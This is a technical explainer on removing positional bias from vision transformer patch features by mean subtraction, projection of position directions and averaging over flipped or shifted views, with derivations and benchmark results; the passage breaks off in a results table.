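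EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a version of the method for cases where the class of every vector is known, as grid position always is. It fits a linear regression that predicts the vector from its class, keeps the residual, and adds back the overall mean. When each grid cell is a class of its own, the regression simply predicts the average for that cell, and the formula reduces to

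$$\tilde y^i(x) = y^i(x) - m^i + \bar m$$

This is exactly the per-position subtraction, so EleutherAI's proof shows that the subtraction changes the features less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit that removes all linear information about position.

The theorem applies to a probe fitted on patches pooled from many images, but a probe fitted within one image can still recover position. In the example, the position is 1 minus the first number in image A and 1 plus the first number in image B. Each rule gives R² = 1 on its own image. Applying A's rule to image B gives predictions of 3, 2 and 1 instead of −1, 0 and 1, for an R² of −9. No single linear rule for both images does better than always predicting 0.

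Subtracting the average guarantees a score of zero for a coordinate probe fit on pooled images, but not for one fit within a single image. Pawlowsky and colleagues fit theirs within one image, which matters when comparing results. K-means on a single micrograph can also still follow the gradient that remains after subtraction.

Subtraction helps matching between images more directly. For two independent images, the expected inner product between patch $i$ of one and patch $j$ of the other is $m^i \cdot m^j$, which tends to be high when the two positions are the same or close together. After subtraction, it is $\lVert \bar m \rVert^2$ for every pair, so location no longer gives any pair an advantage on average, though it still can in individual cases. This holds only approximately for cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the feature vectors.

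Subtracting the average feature at each position is guaranteed to equalise the position means only over the images used to compute the averages. Averages computed from holiday photographs do not equalise the position means of micrographs, and averages computed from a finite sample equalise them only approximately on new images of the same kind.

### Content that has a usual place

Suppose 60% of the patches in the top row of ordinary photographs show sky. Let $s$ be the vector that sky adds to a feature, and ignore all other content. The average feature at the top is the position term plus $0.6s$, so subtracting it removes the position term but also subtracts $0.6s$ from every top patch. A patch that shows sky is left with $s - 0.6s = 0.4s$, and a patch without sky, such as one showing the tip of a tower, is left with $-0.6s$.

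Two patches at the same position still differ by $s$ if only one of them shows sky, but the subtraction distorts comparisons between positions. If 10% of the patches in the bottom row show sky, perhaps because of reflections in water, a sky patch there keeps $0.9s$ and any other patch gets $-0.1s$. Sky is more common in the top row, so a sky patch there keeps less of $s$.

Ignoring position, patches with sky were at 1 on the sky axis before the subtraction, and patches without sky were at 0. Afterwards, the lowest value for a patch with sky is 0.4, and the highest for a patch without sky is −0.1. A single threshold can still separate them, but the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.5, a drop equal to the difference between the two sky rates.

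False matches can also return. Take two top-row patches from different photographs and measure their inner product in units of $\lVert s \rVert^2$:

| Pair of top-row patches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both show sky | 1 | 0.16 |
| One shows sky | 0 | −0.24 |
| Neither shows sky | 0 | 0.36 |

The last column averages zero when weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs, as the theorem requires. But a patch showing a tower and a patch showing a tree now resemble each other more than two sky patches do, because neither contains sky.

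The subtraction can make position easier for a nonlinear model to recover. In the original features, a sky value of 1 could come from either row. After subtraction, 0.4 and −0.6 occur only in the top row, and 0.9 and −0.1 only in the bottom row. This happens because the edit depends on the class label, here the row. EleutherAI warns of this effect and reports that, in its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on edited data often extracted the removed concept better than networks trained on the original data. It advises against training deep networks on such features and expects the edit to be most useful inside a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. Real features vary continuously, so values from different rows would overlap and reveal less about position than in this example.

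### Random placement

The remedy is to average over images in which content is independent of position. If sky appears in 30% of patches at every position, the average map contains $0.3s$ everywhere. Subtracting the map and adding back the overall mean then restores sky patches to $s$ and other patches to 0, so only the position term is removed. The augmented images are used only to estimate the map, so a new photograph still needs just one pass, without augmentation.

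Including a horizontally flipped copy of each image is the simplest way to balance content between left and right. Flipping moves the content but not the position grid, so left-right biases in how photographers compose images cancel out in the average, while left-right differences in the position term remain. Flips don't correct vertical biases, such as sky usually appearing at the top.

Random crops spread sky further down the grid, but not evenly, because the top of any crop still comes from higher in the photograph than its bottom. Suppose the share of sky falls linearly from 60% at the top of a photograph to 0% at the bottom. In crops half as tall as the photograph, taken at random heights, sky makes up on average 45% of the top edge and 15% of the bottom edge. In crops a quarter as tall, it makes up 37.5% and 22.5%. The gap between the top and bottom edges shrinks in proportion to the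 height of the crop.

Adding an upside-down copy of every crop closes the gap, bringing the share of sky in this example to 30% in every row. Shifting each photograph by a random amount and wrapping it around the edges also balances content exactly, but creates a visible seam. These treatments make the images less natural, so the choice is between a confounded average over ordinary photographs and a balanced average over unusual ones. Crops and flipped photographs are still much closer to the training data than a blank image, though.

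A per-position average keeps the location fixed and averages over content. Wang and Gao apply the same principle in reverse, keeping the object fixed and averaging over its location in randomly arranged scenes. Generating the scenes ensures that location and content are independent, but the images are very simple.

A per-position average would need no augmentation for micrographs of textures, such as the 45 in *AutoRASOR*, because their content does not depend on position. With 45 images, the error in the average would be about 15% of the spread across images at each position.

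### Published results

There seems to be no published comparison of DINOv2's or DINOv3's task performance with and without this subtraction that keeps everything else fixed. It is unclear whether one exists for CLIP or for SigLIP, a later model also trained to match images to text.

Results for related methods don't show whether subtracting the average at each position improves performance on a task. Cuttano and colleagues report better keypoint matching with DINOv3, but their method, like that of *DINO-KNN*, projects out directions rather than subtracting a vector. In their main experiments on segmentation and depth, Yang and colleagues compare each model with and without their full denoising method, but don't test subtracting only the average. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* subtracts a per-position average, but to analyse attention rather than to improve results on a task.

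Algebra gives some indication of where the subtraction could help. A linear probe for segmentation computes a score $w_c \cdot y^i + b_c$ for each class $c$. On cleaned features, the score becomes

$$w_c \cdot (y^i - m^i + \bar m) + b_c = w_c \cdot y^i + b_c - w_c \cdot (m^i - \bar m)$$

Subtracting the average feature at each position changes a linear probe's class scores only by an offset that depends on the position and the class. A probe trained on enough raw features can already learn weights that largely ignore position, so it has little to gain. It may even lose accuracy, because subtracting an average taken from ordinary photographs lowers the score for sky at the top of the image, where sky is most likely. Nearest-neighbour matching has no trained weights that could compensate for position, so it probably gains more.

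## Projecting out directions that carry position

Subtracting an average removes the same vector from patches at a given position in every image. This removes too much or too little when the position term is smaller or larger than its average. Projection avoids this error by removing a patch feature's entire component along the directions that carry position. It requires knowing those directions, but not how far position moves a feature along them. However, it also removes any image content along those directions.

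### The projection

The simplest case removes a single direction, represented by a vector $u$ of length 1. The inner product $y \cdot u$ measures how far a patch feature $y$ extends along $u$, so $y - (y \cdot u)\,u$ is the feature with its component along $u$ removed.

For a position subspace with $s$ directions, write the directions as the columns of a $D \times s$ matrix $B$. Each column has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so $B^\top B = I$. If the rows of $F$ are the patch features of an image, the cleaned features are

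$$\tilde F = F\,(I - BB^\top)$$

Here $FB$ contains the coordinates of each feature within the subspace, and $FBB^\top$ is the part of each feature that lies in it. Subtracting that part leaves a remainder perpendicular to every column of $B$. The same matrix applies at every grid position, so unlike an average map it isn't tied to one resolution, although the best directions may change somewhat with resolution.

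If all the position terms $g^i$ lie in the subspace, projection removes them completely. It also removes any interaction that only rescales the position term, as the final layer normalisation does. In the earlier example of a plain and a busy patch, subtracting the average left an error of 0.16 in each, whereas projection leaves no position in either. The remaining content has length 5/13 (0.38) in the plain patch and 16/20 (0.80) in the busy one.

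This difference in length affects later matching. The inner product gives the plain patch little weight because its remaining vector is short. Cosine similarity scales both vectors to length 1, which magnifies whatever the plain patch has left, including noise.

How much of a content vector remains after projection depends on its angle to the position subspace. If there is one position direction and the vector for sky has a cosine of 0.6 with it, projection shortens the sky vector to 0.8 of its length. Projection would leave a sky vector perpendicular to the position direction unchanged and reduce a parallel one to zero.

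### The two-image example after projection

In the two-image example, position moves the features along the first axis. Projecting out $u = (1, 0)$ sets the first number of every feature to zero:

| | Position −1 | Position 0 | Position +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Image B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Projection reduces both slopes to zero, whereas subtracting the mean at each position left slopes of −1 and +1. If the slopes differed because of an interaction between position and content, projection has corrected the difference completely, but if they differed because content varied across each image, it has deleted that content.

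Projection has deleted a difference between the images that has nothing to do with position. The first number averaged 1 in image A and −1 in image B before projection. The two images now differ only in their second number.

The squared variation falls from 32 to 6. Projection removes the 16 that the earlier analysis attributed to position, the 4 attributed to interaction, and 6 of the 12 attributed to the images. Subtraction removed only the 16 for position. Subtraction is therefore better when the position term has a constant size but shares directions with content, while projection is better when the size varies and content makes little use of the position directions.

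The average map from the previous section can also supply the directions to project out. If $B$ spans all the differences $m^i - \bar m$, every position has the same mean after projection, and the theorem about linear predictors also applies. But a map averaged over ordinary photographs includes some sky features, so projecting out its directions would remove the sky direction from every patch.

### Directions from the position embeddings

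In a model with learned position embeddings, a user can take the span of those embeddings as the position subspace, or only their main directions if the full span is too large. The base-size DINOv2, for example, has 37 × 37 = 1,369 positions but only 768 numbers per vector, so its embeddings could span the entire feature space, and removing that span would leave nothing.

Even the main directions do not necessarily carry position at the output, because the directions that carry it can change as features pass through the network. An MLP can respond to position along one direction and add its update along another, and the final normalisation scales each coordinate by a different learned factor.

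Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how the encoding of position changes by fitting a linear probe to each channel (a single number in the feature vector) at every layer. In DINOv2, many channels initially correlate with horizontal position, but these correlations weaken in later layers. A probe that uses all channels together still recovers position about equally well at every layer, so the information remains but its distribution over the channels changes.

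Rotary encoding has no position embedding vectors, so the directions to project out have to come from the features themselves, preferably at the layer that the later task uses. In DINOv3, the channels become more positional with depth, which Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute to the model applying the rotation in every layer.

### Directions from a noise image

Cuttano and colleagues obtain the directions for DINOv3 from one image of random noise:

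1. Draw every pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run the image through the frozen model to get a matrix of patch features, $F_{\text{noise}}$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $F_{\text{noise}} = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how much of the features' total squared length lies along each.
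4. Use the first $s$ columns of $V$ as $B$.

They compute the projection once and store it. Cleaning a new image then takes a single matrix multiplication.

Noise has no layout, so any regular pattern across the patch grid must come from position. In tests by Pawlowsky and colleagues, a linear probe recovered patch coordinates from DINOv3's features of white noise with an R² of 0.98. But the features also differ between patches because each patch contains different noise. The decomposition orders directions by size, not by whether they vary with position, so the lower-ranked ones may reflect the model's response to random texture.

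The procedure also omits the usual step of subtracting the mean feature before the decomposition, so the first direction probably lies close to the mean feature of the noise image. A vector that all patches share raises every cosine similarity, and removing it can improve matching even if it has nothing to do with position. Some of the measured benefit could come from this. Comparing the projection with subtraction of one overall mean would show whether it does.

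The choice of input hardly affects the result. Cuttano and colleagues repeated the estimate with 5 and 10 low-content images, drawn from black, white, horizontal and vertical gradients, and noise. Segmentation on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, reached 57.7% mIoU with either set, compared with 57.6% with the single noise image. The gradient images could have added directions for brightness to the subspace, but if so, this did not lower the score.

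### Directions from a trained position predictor

A more direct way to find positional directions is to train a model to predict position and see which directions it uses. Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) do this in *Franca* for a vision transformer they trained on public images. They call the procedure RASA ("removal of absolute spatial attributes").

They were motivated by the clusters into which DINOv2 sorts patches during training. They ran DINOv2 on photographs and recorded where in the grid each cluster occurred. Some clusters occurred only at particular positions, whatever the image showed. Others depended on both position and content, so a car tyre on the right of an image belonged to a different cluster from one on the left.

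RASA trains a $2 \times D$ matrix $W$ to predict the row and column of each patch from its feature $Z_i$. The true coordinates $y_i$ range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, keeps the predictions in the same range. The loss is the mean squared error over the $n$ patches:

$$\hat y_i = \sigma(W Z_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat y_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

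The prediction depends on the feature only through its inner products with the two rows of $W$, called $w_r$ and $w_c$. RASA makes these rows perpendicular and gives them length 1:

$$u_r = \frac{w_r}{\lVert w_r \rVert}, \qquad u_c = \frac{w_c - (w_c \cdot u_r)\,u_r}{\lVert w_c - (w_c \cdot u_r)\,u_r \rVert}$$

It then removes the part of each feature in the plane that they span:

$$Z_i^{(t)} = Z_i^{(t-1)} - \big(Z_i^{(t-1)} \cdot u_r\big)\,u_r - \big(Z_i^{(t-1)} \cdot u_c\big)\,u_c$$

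Here $t$ counts the rounds. Each round trains a new predictor on the features from the previous round. Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025) continued until the loss stopped improving, which took nine rounds. Each round consists of five passes over Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, with the vision transformer frozen.

#### Why one round is not enough

The direction that predicts position best is generally different from the direction in which position moves the features. Suppose two channels both contain the position $p$ plus independent noise, with a noise variance of 1 in the first channel and 4 in the second:

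$$x_1 = p + n_1, \qquad x_2 = p + n_2$$

A least-squares predictor trusts the cleaner channel more and weights the two in the ratio 4 to 1. Projecting out $(4, 1)$ leaves only the perpendicular direction $(1, -4)$, along which the feature has the value

$$\frac{x_1 - 4x_2}{\sqrt{17}} = \frac{-3p + n_1 - 4n_2}{\sqrt{17}}$$

Position is still there, though with more noise. A second round would find and remove it, but with only two channels, nothing would be left. Position moves the features along $(1, 1)$, so projecting out that direction instead would have left $x_1 - x_2 = n_1 - n_2$, which contains no position. Directions taken from average features or from a noise image follow this movement, so they do not have this particular weakness.

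Another problem is that training on photographs may cause RASA to remove some image content along with position. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so a direction that represents sky helps predict the row, and the predictor is likely to use it. Noise images avoid this problem because they contain no sky.

#### Folding the projection into the weights

Each round multiplies the features by a matrix,

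$$L^{(t)} = I - u_r u_r^\top - u_c u_c^\top$$

and the whole procedure multiplies them by the product of these matrices, $L$. If each new pair of directions is perpendicular to all earlier ones, $L$ equals $I - BB^\top$, where $B$ has two columns per round. The published formula lacks a pair of brackets and has a plus sign before the last term. Taken literally, it would double the column component instead of removing it.

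Venkataramanan and colleagues multiply $L$ into the weights of the model's final layer, so the cleaned model has the same architecture and speed as the original. In a standard vision transformer, the last weight matrix produces only an update, which the block adds to the vector it received, so changing that matrix alone does not apply $L$ to the received vector. $L$ cannot be folded into the final normalisation that follows either, because the normalisation scales each coordinate separately and $L$ is a full matrix. Applying $L$ as a separate multiplication after the normalisation avoids both problems and adds very little computation.

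#### The gains from RASA

RASA has only a small effect on segmentation scores. One test labels each patch of a new image by finding the most similar patches in a large set of annotated images. With the base-size Franca model, a later version of RASA with eight rounds raised mIoU in this test from 76.2% to 76.7% on Pascal VOC and from 35.0% to 35.3% on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. A linear probe trained for segmentation scored the same before and after RASA, at 89.4% on Pascal VOC and 46.0% on ADE20K.

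These gains depend on the number of rounds. After one to six rounds, the look-up score on ADE20K was between 34.2% and 34.8%, below the 35.0% for untreated features. It exceeded 35.0% only at eight and ten rounds. The best score, at eight rounds, was higher by only a fraction of a point, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best setting.

The unchanged linear probe is what algebra would predict. Write $P = I - BB^\top$. For any weight vector $w$,

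$$w \cdot (P y) = (P w) \cdot y$$

so a probe on the raw features can compute every score that a probe on the projected features can. Projection can't improve the best fit to the training data, though it might still help the probe on new images by denying it a misleading cue. The look-up test, which has no trained weights, did gain slightly.

The training itself is cheap. About 10,000 images were enough, and it made little difference whether they showed whole scenes or single objects.

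### Zeroing the most positional channels

The simplest projection deletes whole channels, so the columns of $B$ are coordinate axes. Pawlowsky and colleagues looked for channels whose values resemble a ramp, rising steadily from left to right, top to bottom, along a diagonal or outwards from the centre. They fitted a probe from each channel of the small DINOv2 to each ramp and averaged the scores over 100 micrographs.

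A few channels showed almost the same gradient for every image, including a satellite photograph, a micrograph of a nickel alloy, and everyday textures. Pawlowsky and colleagues set the four most positional channels to zero. This needs no decomposition and takes one line of code.

This removes the most visible gradients but very little of the positional information, since R² on micrographs falls only from 0.86 to 0.84. Many other channels each carry a little information about position, and a probe can combine them. Deleting channels cannot fully remove a direction that spans hundreds of them unless all of those channels are deleted.

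Zeroing was more useful as an aid to training. When Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 with ALiBi to reproduce its original features, they zeroed these four channels, which made weak long-range gradients less likely to return. Zeroing was not enough by itself, since a model they fine-tuned the same way but with sinusoidal position embeddings relearned the gradients.

### How many directions to remove

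The three methods that take their directions from the output remove very different shares of the feature space:

| Work | Source of the directions | Directions removed | Share of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuttano and colleagues | One noise image, large DINOv3 | 500 of 1,024 | 49% |
| Venkataramanan and colleagues | Nine trained predictors, base Franca | 18 of 768 | 2% |
| Pawlowsky and colleagues | Single channels, small DINOv2 | 4 of 384 | 1% |

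A rank of 500 is surprisingly high, because the coloured maps of noise and flat textures suggested that the position subspace had few dimensions. Cuttano and colleagues varied the rank $s$ and measured segmentation on COCO and on PASCAL-Part, which labels parts of objects such as a dog's ear. As $s$ increased, scores rose above those of the raw features, levelled off over a broad range, and then fell as the projection removed too many directions. The team chose 500 by cross-validation on COCO's training images and used it for all datasets.

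Removing half the space can do little damage to content matching. If content vectors point in random directions relative to the subspace, each keeps on average 524/1,024, or 51%, of its squared length, and therefore about 0.72 of its length. Because they all shrink by roughly this factor, the cosine similarities between them change little. Matching gets worse only when the remaining directions are too few to tell different kinds of content apart, or when the content that matters lies mostly in the removed half.

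The broad plateau does not show what most of the 500 directions carry. Cuttano and colleagues take the stable improvement as a sign that the removed subspace has no meaningful content. The improvement could also be stable if a few directions carried position and the rest carried content that other directions duplicate.

In a further experiment, Cuttano and colleagues computed principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from COCO training images, separately for raw and projected features. They then matched keypoints using only the first $d$ components. Projected features did better at every $d$, with an advantage of 7.8 points of PCK@0.10 at 32 components that shrank to 2.8 points as $d$ grew.

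This pattern suggests that position takes up several of the leading components in the raw features, which leaves fewer for content when only 32 are available. It also shows that the removed directions are of little use for matching keypoints. They could still help with another task, such as labelling sky, where height in the image is useful. Cuttano and colleagues give this example, and they do not claim to have removed all positional information.

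A fixed rank also doesn't transfer between model sizes. Removing 500 directions from the base DINOv3 model's 768-dimensional features leaves 268 dimensions, but the small model's features have only 384, so it needs a lower rank.

### Keypoint matching

The clearest test of the noise-image projection is SPair-71k, a benchmark of image pairs with matching points marked on the same kind of object. For each marked point in one image, Cuttano and colleagues chose the patch of the other image with the highest cosine similarity. No training or later processing could hide a fault in the features. The table gives PCK in per cent for DINOv3, before and after projection:

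| Model | PCK@0.05 | PCK@0.10 | PCK@0.15 | PCK@0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 53.2 → 55.6 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.0 → 59.9 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 60.3 → 62.1 | 66.4 → 68.6 |

Projection helps in all twelve cases, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. The base model gains most. It is no better than the small model at a threshold of 0.20 without projection, but projection raises it to the level of the raw large model. It is unclear why the base model gains most, since the gains do not rise or fall steadily with model size.

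The gains grow as the threshold becomes looser. This would happen if projection mainly corrects large errors, such as a match on the wrong side of the object, and often moves the prediction to the right area but not to the exact point. In four examples that Cuttano and colleagues selected as illustrations, the prediction's relative error was 46% to 97% with the raw features and 3% to 8% with the projected features.

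Cuttano and colleagues report that DINOv2 gains at most 0.3 points from the same treatment, although the probes of Pawlowsky and colleagues recovered position from the base DINOv2 with an R² of 0.76 on micrographs and 0.89 on noise. These results are compatible because position can be easy to detect without doing much harm to matching. For example, if the position term is a tenth as long as the content term, it contributes only about 1% as much to the inner product of two patches as matching content does. A probe can still recover position accurately if content rarely varies along the same direction.

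### Segmentation across images

The segmentation method of Cuttano and colleagues, INSID3, uses both raw and projected features. Given a reference image with an outlined object, it segments a new image in four steps:

1. It groups the patches of the new image into small regions by repeatedly merging similar ones, using raw features.
2. It finds the most similar reference patch for every new patch, using projected features, and keeps the regions in which at least one match falls inside the outline.
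3. It selects the region whose average projected feature is most similar to that of the outlined object.
4. It adds other regions that resemble both the outlined object in projected features and the selected region in raw features.

Projection raises mIoU by 3.1 points on COCO, from 54.5% to 57.6%, and by 2.7 points on PASCAL-Part, to 50.5%.

Raw features work for grouping patches within an image because neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, and the positional component makes their features more alike. Between two images, that component produces false matches because the same object can appear in a different place in each.

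The published results support part of this reasoning. INSID3 scores 54.6% on COCO and 48.5% on PASCAL-Part when it evaluates regions only by their similarity to the reference, and 57.6% and 50.5% when it also uses their similarity to the selected region. Similarity within the image therefore helps, but this comparison does not show that raw features measure it better than projected ones. Raw features might do worse on a homogeneous micrograph, where k-means clusters of raw features followed location.

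Projection also helps other methods. Cuttano and colleagues applied it to GF-SAM, which finds matching points between two images and passes them to Segment Anything, a model that outlines the object at a given point. With DINOv3 features, projection improved GF-SAM's results on all nine datasets and raised its average from 47.0% to 48.8%.

*DINO-KNN*, a paper from a different group, also tests the noise-image projection. Its method stores every labelled patch of the reference images and gives each new patch the label that wins a weighted vote among its 15 nearest neighbours. It applies the projection, with 500 directions, to all the features it uses. Leaving out the projection lowers the average mIoU over eight datasets from 37.8% to 35.2% with one reference image and from 50.2% to 48.1% with five.

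These averages combine a larger gain on natural images with a smaller one on medical images. With one reference, projection adds 4.0 points on natural images and 1.2 on medical images. With five, it adds 3.5 and 0.7. The benefit with five references disappears on the three ultrasound datasets, which show the heart, the fetal abdomen, and the fetal head during labour. *DINO-KNN* attributes this to their fixed layout. The same anatomy appears in about the same place in every scan, so a match by position is often correct, and projection removes a useful cue along with a harmful one.

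That explanation is plausible but does not fit every dataset. Chest X-rays also have a fixed layout, yet projection improved GF-SAM more on them than on any other dataset, from 56.1% to 60.0%.

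## Averaging features over shifted and flipped views

Unlike subtraction and projection, averaging over views doesn't require an estimate of the position term or its directions. It runs the model on the same image at several places in the grid and averages the features for each part of the image. The content term moves with the image while the position term stays with the grid, so the average keeps the content term and weakens the position term. Each additional view requires another run of the model.

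### The procedure

Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2024), in *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, describe the procedure for any set of transformations that can be undone:

1. Apply each transformation, such as a shift or a flip, to the image.
2. Run each transformed image through the frozen model.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image, so that every pixel gets the feature of its patch.
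4. Undo the transformation on each enlarged map, which returns every feature to the part of the image it describes.
5. Average the maps.

Step 3 matters only for shifts smaller than a patch. After a flip or a shift by whole patches, each feature maps directly back to its original position in the grid.

Suppose a shift $t$ moves the content of patch $i$ to grid position $i+t$. Under additivity and equivariance, the model's feature there is $\mu + f^i(x) + g^{i+t}$. Let $T_i$ be the set of shifts that keep this content inside the frame. The average over them is

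$$\bar y^i(x) = \mu + f^i(x) + \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} g^{i+t}$$

Averaging leaves the content term unchanged. It replaces the patch's own position term with the mean of the position terms at all the locations where the content appeared.

The position term only has to stay the same across views of one image, so it can differ between images. In the two-image example, this resolves the ambiguity that the earlier methods could not. We can average each patch's features over image A and its mirror image. If the content is uniform, the mirror image is identical and gives the same features, so the leftmost patch has (0, 1) in the original view and (2, 1) in the mirrored view, where it is on the right. All three patches then average to (1, 1). If the content varies, the leftmost patch has (4, 1) in the mirrored view, and the three averages are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each result is correct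 for its case, whereas subtraction and projection each give the same answer in both cases.

Averaging over shifted and flipped views depends more on equivariance than the earlier methods do. If the model's features encode "dog" less strongly when the dog is upside down, the average mixes two different content terms.

### What shifts remove

If shifts wrap around the edges and the set includes every possible shift, each patch appears at every position once. The mean position term is then the same everywhere, which removes all trace of position. On a 37 × 37 grid this takes 1,369 runs of the model, and almost every view contains a visible seam. Using fewer shifts leaves some of the position signal in the average. With four evenly spaced shifts along each axis, or 16 runs, a steady left-to-right ramp in that signal becomes four short ramps, each with a quarter of the original range.

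Shifts without wrapping are usually small, because a large one pushes much of the image out of the frame. Averaging over small shifts replaces each position term with an average over its neighbourhood, which blurs the position pattern and removes most of its fine detail. For example, if the pattern alternates between +1 and −1 from one patch to the next, averaging over shifts of up to five patches either way reduces its amplitude to 1/11.

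Averaging over shifted views leaves a smooth position pattern almost unchanged. If the position term rises steadily from left to right, the positions to the left of a patch lower the average exactly as much as those to the right raise it, so the patch keeps its original position term. The pattern changes only near the border. Content at the left edge cannot move further left without leaving the frame, so its average covers only positions to the right. With shifts of up to 15% of the image width, the slope stays the same in the middle and halves in the outer 15% on each side.

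DINOv2's position term has both a fine-grained part and smooth gradients. Averaging over small shifts should reduce the fine-grained part but do little about the gradients.

### What flips and rotations remove

Let $r$ and $c$ be a patch's row and column, measured from the centre of the grid. A left-right flip moves its content from column $c$ to column $-c$, so averaging the two views leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(r,c) + g(r,-c)\big)$$

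Averaging over the flip cancels any part of the position term that changes sign and keeps any part that looks the same in a mirror. For example, a ramp from left to right cancels exactly, while a bump in the middle of the grid doesn't change. Adding top-bottom flips or rotations cancels ramps in other directions, but a round pattern about the centre remains because it looks the same under all of them.

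The table shows how much of three simple patterns each set of views leaves.

| Views | Runs of the model | Left-right ramp | Top-bottom ramp | Round bump at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and left-right flip | 2 | none | all | all |
| Original, left-right flip, top-bottom flip | 3 | a third | a third | all |
| The same, with the original counted twice | 3 | half | half | all |
| Original, both flips, half turn | 4 | none | none | all |
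| Four quarter turns | 4 | none | none | all |
| All wrapped shifts | one per patch | none | none | none |

The third row matches the set Docherty and colleagues list for their experiments. They add that leaving out the repeated original would also work, and under the additive model it would work better. Replacing the repeated original with the half turn, which combines the two flips, would remove both ramps and keep the nominal number of views at four.

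### Results on photographs and micrographs

Docherty and colleagues wanted sharper feature maps and treated the reduction in positional bias as a side benefit. They used the small DINOv2 model with registers and reduced the spacing between its patches from 14 pixels to 4, so that neighbouring patches overlapped. They then averaged the features over shifts of one and two pixels in eight directions, combined with flips. Shifts this small hardly change a patch's place in the grid, so only the flips can do much to reduce positional bias.

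The clearest example is a micrograph classifier that learned location along with texture from a few unevenly placed labels. Adding flips reduced the problem, but a bias towards the centre remained, as the derivation predicts.

Pawlowsky and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, later judged averaging over flips and rotations moderately successful. They noted that it increased the running time and left centre-symmetric bias in place. That bias matters in DINOv2 because some of the model's most positional channels follow a radial gradient.

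There is also a measured gain on photographs. On DUTS, a dataset for separating the main object from its background, Docherty and colleagues report these overlap scores:

| Views | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Original only | 63.8% |
| Flips | 64.7% |
| Small shifts | 64.8% |
| Flips and small shifts | 65.4% |

The small shifts help as much as the flips, although they barely touch position. Averaging must therefore improve features in some other way too.

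Averaging over shifted views can improve segmentation without removing position, because it reduces the effect of where the patch borders fall. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, tested this by shifting images half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions, then averaging the aligned predictions with those for the original. Segmentation on ADE20K rose from 43.8% to 45.2% mIoU with DINOv2 and from 48.8% to 49.6% with DINOv3. A half-patch shift leaves a smooth position gradient almost unchanged, so a gain of about a point after view averaging is weak evidence that the method has removed position.

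Flips can also remove useful information about position. Docherty and colleagues left them out when segmenting micrographs of human T-cells, because position helped the classifier distinguish the central cell from those around it.

### The cost of extra views

Combining transformations multiplies the number of views to process, so sixteen small shifts and four flip settings make 64 views. Docherty and colleagues found that the small DINOv2 took 0.04 seconds for one view and 1.57 seconds for 64, while memory use rose from 281 to 4,008 megabytes. Processing the views one after another kept memory near 500 megabytes but took 1.98 seconds.

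Many of those runs may add little. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Ercan's four views raised DINOv3's score from 52.90% to 53.53% and the time per image from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Sixteen views reached 53.58% and took 347 milliseconds. These figures apply to half-patch effects, but removing a position pattern that spans the whole grid could require a different set of views.

Another way to reduce computation is to use extra views only where they are likely to matter. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) describes a classifier for tissue images that does this. When its first prediction for an image is uncertain, it averages predictions over all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns, which takes eight times the computation. Averaging corrects some predictions but makes others wrong, so using it on fewer images can also introduce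 fewer new errors.

Averaging the inputs and running the model once does not work. Ercan averaged the patch vectors of several shifted images before the first attention layer. For a DINOv3 segmentation model trained on computer-generated street scenes and tested on real ones, the score fell from 51.9% to 44.5%.

### Training a model to reproduce the average

A second model can learn to produce the averaged features from a single view, so the extra runs are needed only during training. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called PH-Reg, which starts from two copies of a pre-trained model, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 added registers.

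For each training image, the teacher processes the original and nine altered views. Each altered view is randomly shifted horizontally and vertically by up to 15% of the image's side, and has a 50% chance of being flipped left to right. Shifts are whole numbers of patches, and white fills the gaps. PH-Reg moves the teacher's features back into place and averages them, using only the views that include a given patch to compute its average. The student receives the original image and learns to match this average in direction and length. Training changes only the registers, the position embeddings, the first layer that turns patches into vectors, and the last transformer block.

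Chen and colleagues prove that the average is the best single target in the least-squares sense. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the features of one patch in the different views, then for any vector $v$

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert v_k - v \rVert^2 = n\,\lVert v - \bar v \rVert^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert v_k - \bar v \rVert^2$$

and only the first term depends on $v$, so the minimum is at $v = \bar v$. Fitting one free vector per patch to all the views by gradient descent would reach the same answer more slowly. Computing the average takes less than 200 milliseconds per image, about a hundredth of the time needed to fit a neural field. The comparison is not quite like for like, because a neural-field fit can include an explicit position term, which a plain average lacks.

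The choice of views limits how much position information averaging can remove from the target. The flips cancel most of a left-right ramp, leaving about a tenth on average because the unflipped original is included. But no view is upside down and the shifts are small, so a top-to-bottom ramp stays almost unchanged in the target. Chen and colleagues did not test how well a probe recovers position from the student. They had the broader aim of removing any artefact that does not move with the image, and they doubt that position embeddings fully explain such artefacts.

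#### Measured gains

The results for DINOv2 are the easiest to interpret, because its teacher is the unmodified model. Linear probes gave these scores:

| Features | Pascal VOC, mIoU | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 84.1% | 47.8% | 0.457 |
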